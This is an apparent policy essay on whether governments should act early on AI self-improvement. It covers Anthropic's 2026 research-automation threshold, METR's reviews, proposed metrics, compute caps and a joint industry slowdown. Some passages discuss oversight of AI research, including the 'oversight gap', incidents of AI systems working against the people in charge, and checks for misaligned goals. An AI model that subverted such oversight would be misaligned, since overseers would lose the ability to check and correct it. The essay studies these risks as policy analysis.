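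The essay contrasts these steps with "extraordinary" measures, which restrict activity before anyone has shown harm, burden people who are not responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. In one precedent, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI could last, because AI methods are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Controls on nuclear weapons, by contrast, benefit from a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

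In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extended its exponential growth and expected a pandemic, while others reasoned that very bad outcomes are rare. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that governments should have acted on their best guess. It acknowledges that critics could cite false alarms, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. One pandemic can't show how often such extrapolations come true, but a government that ignores a risk because it can't calculate the probability is in practice treating that probability as zero.

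The two groups also disagree about what kind of uncertainty this is. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could resolve the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations settled the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not help much. The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction makes little sense, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. Even if the distinction holds, it supports waiting only if research will give an answer soon. Astronomers knew which observations they needed, but Toner and colleagues expect new data on AI research to leave the main dispute unresolved.

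Resilience also has weaknesses. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary defences with good passwords, which stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, and expects a superintelligent opponent to be more like the agency. Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that US governments have invested little in it, and that even widely supported steps, such as transparency rules, had not led to concrete federal action by May 2026. If strengthening hospitals and power grids takes years, that is a reason to start on the policy they favour before the evidence is clear.

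A restriction that lasts only a few months could still be useful if defenders use that time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for short-term limits on access to advanced models, but warn that relying on restrictions alone would leave society exposed once those restrictions failed. A sharp acceleration in AI progress could also keep restrictions effective for longer. Toner and colleagues expect that automated research might widen the gap between companies' private models and open ones, so rivals might no longer catch up within months.

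### Whether early work keeps its value

Some doubts about acting early concern safety research, where work on today's models might be useless for tomorrow's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a stock of safety knowledge $S$ that changes at the rate

$$\dot{S} = \sigma(F)\,y(s) - d\,\dot{F}\,S.$$

Here $F$ is AI capability, $s$ is the share of effort that goes to safety, $\sigma(F)\,y(s)$ is the new knowledge this effort produces, and $d$ is how fast old knowledge loses value as capability advances. The danger at any moment is $h(F)e^{-S}$, where $h(F)$ is the danger with no safety knowledge, so each extra unit of $S$ cuts the danger by about 63%.

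In this model, delaying a period of safety research can be worthwhile because stronger AI systems may make the research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But all the systems built during the delay have less protection. If stronger systems don't make the research more productive and knowledge keeps its full value, it is best to do the research first.

A sharp bend would give reasons both to wait and to act early. AI that speeds up other research would presumably speed up safety research too, and rapid advances would make old results obsolete sooner. Both are reasons to save some effort for later. But a bend would also shorten the time left to use that effort, and a company in a race might not pause as planned. Work that helps with many generations of models, such as training inspectors or building secure test facilities, loses less value, so it is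 safer to do early.

### Whether slow diffusion leaves time

Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the world may change slowly. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much economic effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study showing that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If economic effects continue to lag behind capabilities, governments could observe the early effects of faster AI research and respond before the largest ones arrive.

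The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users matter more than the average ones. In its scenarios, the most eager users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies face few barriers to using their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. These figures show that AI spreads quickly among such users, but they are weak evidence of how much people rely on it for important decisions.

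Kapoor and Narayanan themselves limit the argument to effects on work. Criminals do not need to reorganise a large company before using a new model in a cyberattack, so slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on defenders keeping up with attackers.

For other effects, the delay depends on how easily AI's research skills carry over to new fields. Toner and colleagues say this would be slower if AI needed large amounts of data from each field or had to learn through slow experiments in the real world. Either would leave a gap between automated research and its wider effects, which could give governments time to respond. If AI can instead learn new tasks from a few examples and practise in simulations, the gap could be short.

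Slow diffusion could delay the warning signs of faster AI research as well as the harm. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, thinks AI research could speed up dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice. Commentators might even conclude that automated research had been empty hype. A government that watched only employment and economic growth might then gain no time from the delay, whereas one with good information from inside the companies could use all of it. People who expect slow diffusion therefore have as much reason as anyone to want that information.

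### Which steps depend on the forecast

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree strongly about self-improvement, but in November 2025 their teams published a list of points they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. Both teams want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire more technical experts. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers. They agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

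The table compares these steps with others whose value depends more on the forecast.

| Step | If no bend comes | If a bend comes | When to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, audits and whistleblower protection | Helps people understand ordinary AI risks | Makes a timely warning more likely | Under every forecast |
| Better cyber and biological defences | Protects against existing threats | Limits some of the harm | Under every forecast |
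| Emergency plans | Wastes a little money | Saves months | Unless a bend is extremely unlikely |
| Promoting open models | Spreads power and helps defenders | May make dangerous AI harder to contain | If a bend is unlikely |
| Licences for powerful models | Slows useful work and concentrates power | May buy time | If a bend is likely |
| Joint US–China control of new AI chips | Gives governments great power for little benefit | May prevent an unsafe race | If a bend is likely |

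The measures in the first two rows have drawbacks. Audits take up experts' time, and strict reporting rules could have the side effects that Toner and colleagues describe. But these measures' value doesn't depend on who is right about self-improvement, so a government has little to gain by waiting for forecasters to agree.

Open models are a harder case because a policy of promoting them is only partly reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting them cautiously for now, while staying ready to change course. A government can stop supporting new open releases, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

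Licences are easier to reverse in principle. A law could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, which would limit the harm if the law proved unnecessary. Expiry dates don't always work, since agencies and companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it. That risk is a good reason to judge a restriction partly by how easily a later government could remove it.

The most demanding step in the table is joint control of chips, part of the AI Futures Project plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither country trusts the other, so the plan requires both to know where all existing chips are. That would take a long time to arrange, and a government that waited until a bend was clearly likely could easily start too late. The two countries could begin with less demanding parts, such as testing ways to verify where chips are, without yet agreeing to joint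 control.

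## Tying policy to measured thresholds

People who disagree about how likely an event is can still agree on what to do if it happens. In a conditional commitment, a company or government names a measurement, a threshold and the action it will take if the measurement reaches that threshold. Suppose a restriction would cost AI companies $1 billion. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of reaching the threshold expects the commitment to cost $50 million, and may accept that to settle the dispute. Someone who sees a 60% chance gets a restriction that they think will probably take effect. The two may therefore agree on the commitment even though they would not agree to impose the restriction today.

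The idea has had one serious test. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, in September 2023. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had met one of the policy's thresholds, which concerns the automation of AI research.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which has two main conditions:

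1. Anthropic observes, or expects, two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. The new pace has to be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.

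Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring an even greater acceleration.

The second condition is easy to satisfy. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI and Tadepalli attributes less than half, but even 44% is plausibly a substantial part. Whether the rule is met therefore depends almost entirely on whether progress has doubled. Comparing against the fastest earlier pace is a sensible safeguard, because otherwise a return to normal after a slow year could look like a doubling.

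Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The company plans to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the goals it intended, and risk reports with outside review. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal for its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, five weeks before it declared the threshold met.

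Anthropic keeps these plans separate from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The threshold therefore serves mainly as a warning. A sceptic gives up little by accepting it, but someone who expects a sharp bend gets far less from it than from the restriction in the example above.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

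| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic, in its first prospectus: it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Anthropic, in an amended prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has in the past missed an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 5 | METR: Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
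| November 9 | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 by itself does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic, in a second amendment: it has met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expects |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

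The August statement was firmer than the evidence behind it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in that month's risk report that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into its products. METR read a private version of the report, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the central estimate in that version as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

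METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also finds that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's "not yet" was therefore defensible. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so readers who were reassured by "not yet" learned much less from it than they thought.

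The evidence had been even thinner six months earlier. Anthropic's February report put the risk from automated research at very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on nonpublic evidence. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before full automation. METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone.

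### A sharp line and a wide range

METR estimates from Anthropic's benchmark index that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, before allowing for other ways of analysing the data. However careful Anthropic was, it could not have clearly established whether the pace had more than doubled.

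A rule with a sharp threshold therefore has to specify how sure the company must be. With errors of this size, a company that acts only when the whole interval lies above 2 has to wait for an estimate of about 2.5, while one that acts as soon as the interval reaches 2 will act at about 1.4. The choice between them should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If acting too late is ten times as bad as acting needlessly, a 9% chance of having crossed the threshold is enough to justify action, and that corresponds to an estimate of about 1.5. Anthropic could also have used several thresholds with a smaller step at each, so that a difference of a few hundredths in the estimate would matter less.

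A doubling in the rate of progress also takes time to show up, because for the first few months it looks much like one unusually good model. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and has recently risen at a rate of about 29. After four months at the new pace, the company's models would be less than 5 points above the old trend, about as far above it as Mythos Preview alone was in April. Zinner adds that the research behind a benchmark result took place well before the result.

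Anthropic addresses this delay by using the word "expects" in its threshold, which lets the company declare the threshold met before any trend proves it, as it did in November. But this brings back the disagreement over forecasts that a measured threshold is supposed to avoid. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's assessment. Relying on expectations led Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner, but a company that preferred to stay quiet could delay the declaration by forecasting less acceleration.

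### The company as its own judge

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. This argument has some merit, since publishing methods for faster research would bring about the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn of. But it only justifies hiding the evidence from competitors, and a government body that can keep secrets could still see it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

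The company also has a great deal of money at stake. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan presented to investors, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. The company is therefore selling shares on the promise of self-improvement while deciding whether that self-improvement has become dangerous. A claim of rapid acceleration may attract investors even as it alarms regulators, so the company has reasons both to announce one and to stay silent. The announcement came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

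Anthropic can also rewrite its own rule. Three new versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Revisions may well improve a rule that depends on measurements this new, but a commitment that one party can change at will gives the other party little security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

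### Measuring the research instead of the models

Measurements of AI research itself could reveal a change earlier than benchmarks, which measure what the research has already produced. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen such measurements. The table lists some of them, with a rough judgment of how much warning each would provide.

| Metric | What a change could mean | Warning |
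|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | The company lets AI systems do more without approval | Earliest, since permission comes before the work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI is taking over judgment as well as engineering | Early |
| Distribution of computing power | Agents are running more of the company's experiments | Early, often before the resulting models exist |
| Researchers' time | People are moving from doing the work to checking it | Early |
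| Capital share of research spending | Chips are replacing salaries | Within a few quarters |
| Number of researchers | AI is replacing people | Late, since companies may keep hiring for years |
| AI subversion incidents | AI systems are working against the people in charge | Possibly too late |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share fairly easy for a company to track. Outsiders can already roughly estimate the first two from public sources. Checking how well past oversight worked takes the most effort, because someone has to search old decisions for mistakes that reviewers missed.

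No single metric is reliable. A falling headcount might mean AI is replacing researchers, or the company is short of money. But if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more faults in its work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

Oversight may be a better basis for a rule than the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues are most concerned with what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers lose touch with the details. It can also narrow the gap because AI systems leave fuller records than people do and can help check one another. A company could, for instance, promise not to give its agents new permissions while its reviewers miss more than a set share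 of deliberately planted errors. This would address the danger directly, and the company could test it in weeks without knowing whether the speed of progress had doubled.

The likely objections concern commercial secrets and the privacy of staff whose time the company would track. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets, but they could hide the most important event, a sharp acceleration at one company. If five companies of equal size report together and one doubles its experiments, the total rises by only 20%, so a regulator watching for such a bend needs each company's figures.

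### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside evaluator with access to a company's records can judge evidence that the public never sees. METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR saw far more for the assessment of research speed, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

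In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its employees', as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Permanent on-site evaluators could give several months more warning than public benchmarks do. In its assessment, METR dated models from the day they became available to most of Anthropic's staff, when a model can start helping to build its successor. An on-site evaluator could notice at about that time whether experiments were getting faster, and could check the company's reasoning before the company made a determination instead of three months afterward.

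Few people object to the principle, but people disagree about how much evaluators should be allowed to publish. Brinsa reports that METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Letting evaluators publish more would reduce that reliance but increase the risk to Anthropic's secrets. Requiring evaluators to give a full account to a government would be a better compromise than asking the public to trust either party. With that requirement, it would also matter less whether Anthropic kept inviting them.

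### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, comes closest to requiring reports on research automation. Large AI developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

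As passed, neither law requires a company to report how much of its research AI carries out, how it divides its computing power or how fast its models are improving. A threshold such as Anthropic's could gain legal force in California if a company included it in its published framework, but companies can leave it out. At the federal level, Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

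Anthropic's most up-to-date disclosures came through a different kind of law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public in the United States to tell investors about important risks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contained the "may imminently meet" warning, and the next amendment, eight days later, contained the determination itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In effect, these investor rules led to faster reporting than the safety policy did. But they cover only companies that sell shares to the public, and their purpose is to warn investors about losing money.

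A law on research automation could require companies to report a few of the metrics above every month or quarter. Quarterly reports would still leave a sizeable gap, because if progress doubled in speed, three months would bring what used to take six. Requiring companies to report within days once they expect to cross a threshold would close most of that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them voluntarily.

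### Limits on experiment compute

A threshold could also trigger a limit on experiment compute, which would slow research directly, whereas reports only reveal how fast it is going. Greenblatt's rough formula, in which the speed of software progress is $L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$, gives an idea of how strict it would have to be. Holding progress to twice its old speed when AI multiplies researchers' labour by $L$ requires

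$$C = \left(\frac{2}{L^{0.55}}\right)^{1/0.45}.$$

A company could keep 86% of the experiment compute it would have had on its old trend if the uplift were fourfold, but only 28% if it were tenfold. The compute limit would therefore have to tighten as AI improved. Whoever set it would need to know the uplift, but estimates at Anthropic range from about twofold to twelvefold.

A fixed cap would be simpler because it would not need an estimate of uplift, but better models would still speed up research under it. Either kind of cap would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can test ideas, train final models and answer customers' questions. A company could relabel an experiment to move it into another category. When OpenAI restricted one class of model in August, most of the computing power this freed went to other models. Safety research needs experiments too, and exempting it would create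 another category open to dispute.

The records needed to enforce a cap would show a company shifting chips towards experiments months before the results appeared in its models. The cap itself gives no such warning, which is a good reason to require the records first and leave the cap for later. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to restricting activity before anyone has shown harm applies fully to the cap, but much less to the records.

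### A joint slowdown

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. METR estimated that Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

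Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that a company pausing alone changes who is in the lead, and that everyone may be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. This commitment is also conditional, but it depends on rivals' behaviour instead of a benchmark score. If several leading companies made the same promise, none would have to go first. However, the promise requires no action until someone builds a way to verify compliance.

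Verification is the hardest part of agreeing to a pause. Several companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo because its chips also have ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

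A slowdown would give people more time to prepare after a warning. If a company moving at twice the old pace slowed back to it, they would have twelve months instead of six to prepare for the next year's worth of progress. But the systems for verifying a slowdown have to exist before it starts, so a threshold that triggers a joint slowdown needs an earlier one that triggers building those systems. Anthropic's determination in November would have been a reasonable point to start building them, at the latest.

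In the United States, antitrust law is a further obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can test models and share some safety findings without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

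The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared safety tests and common methods of measurement. An agreement to develop models more slowly is much closer to what the law forbids, so companies that relied on guidance alone would be taking a serious risk. A statute that set the same threshold and the same response for every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. The statute would not bind developers in other countries, who would still have to agree to inspections.
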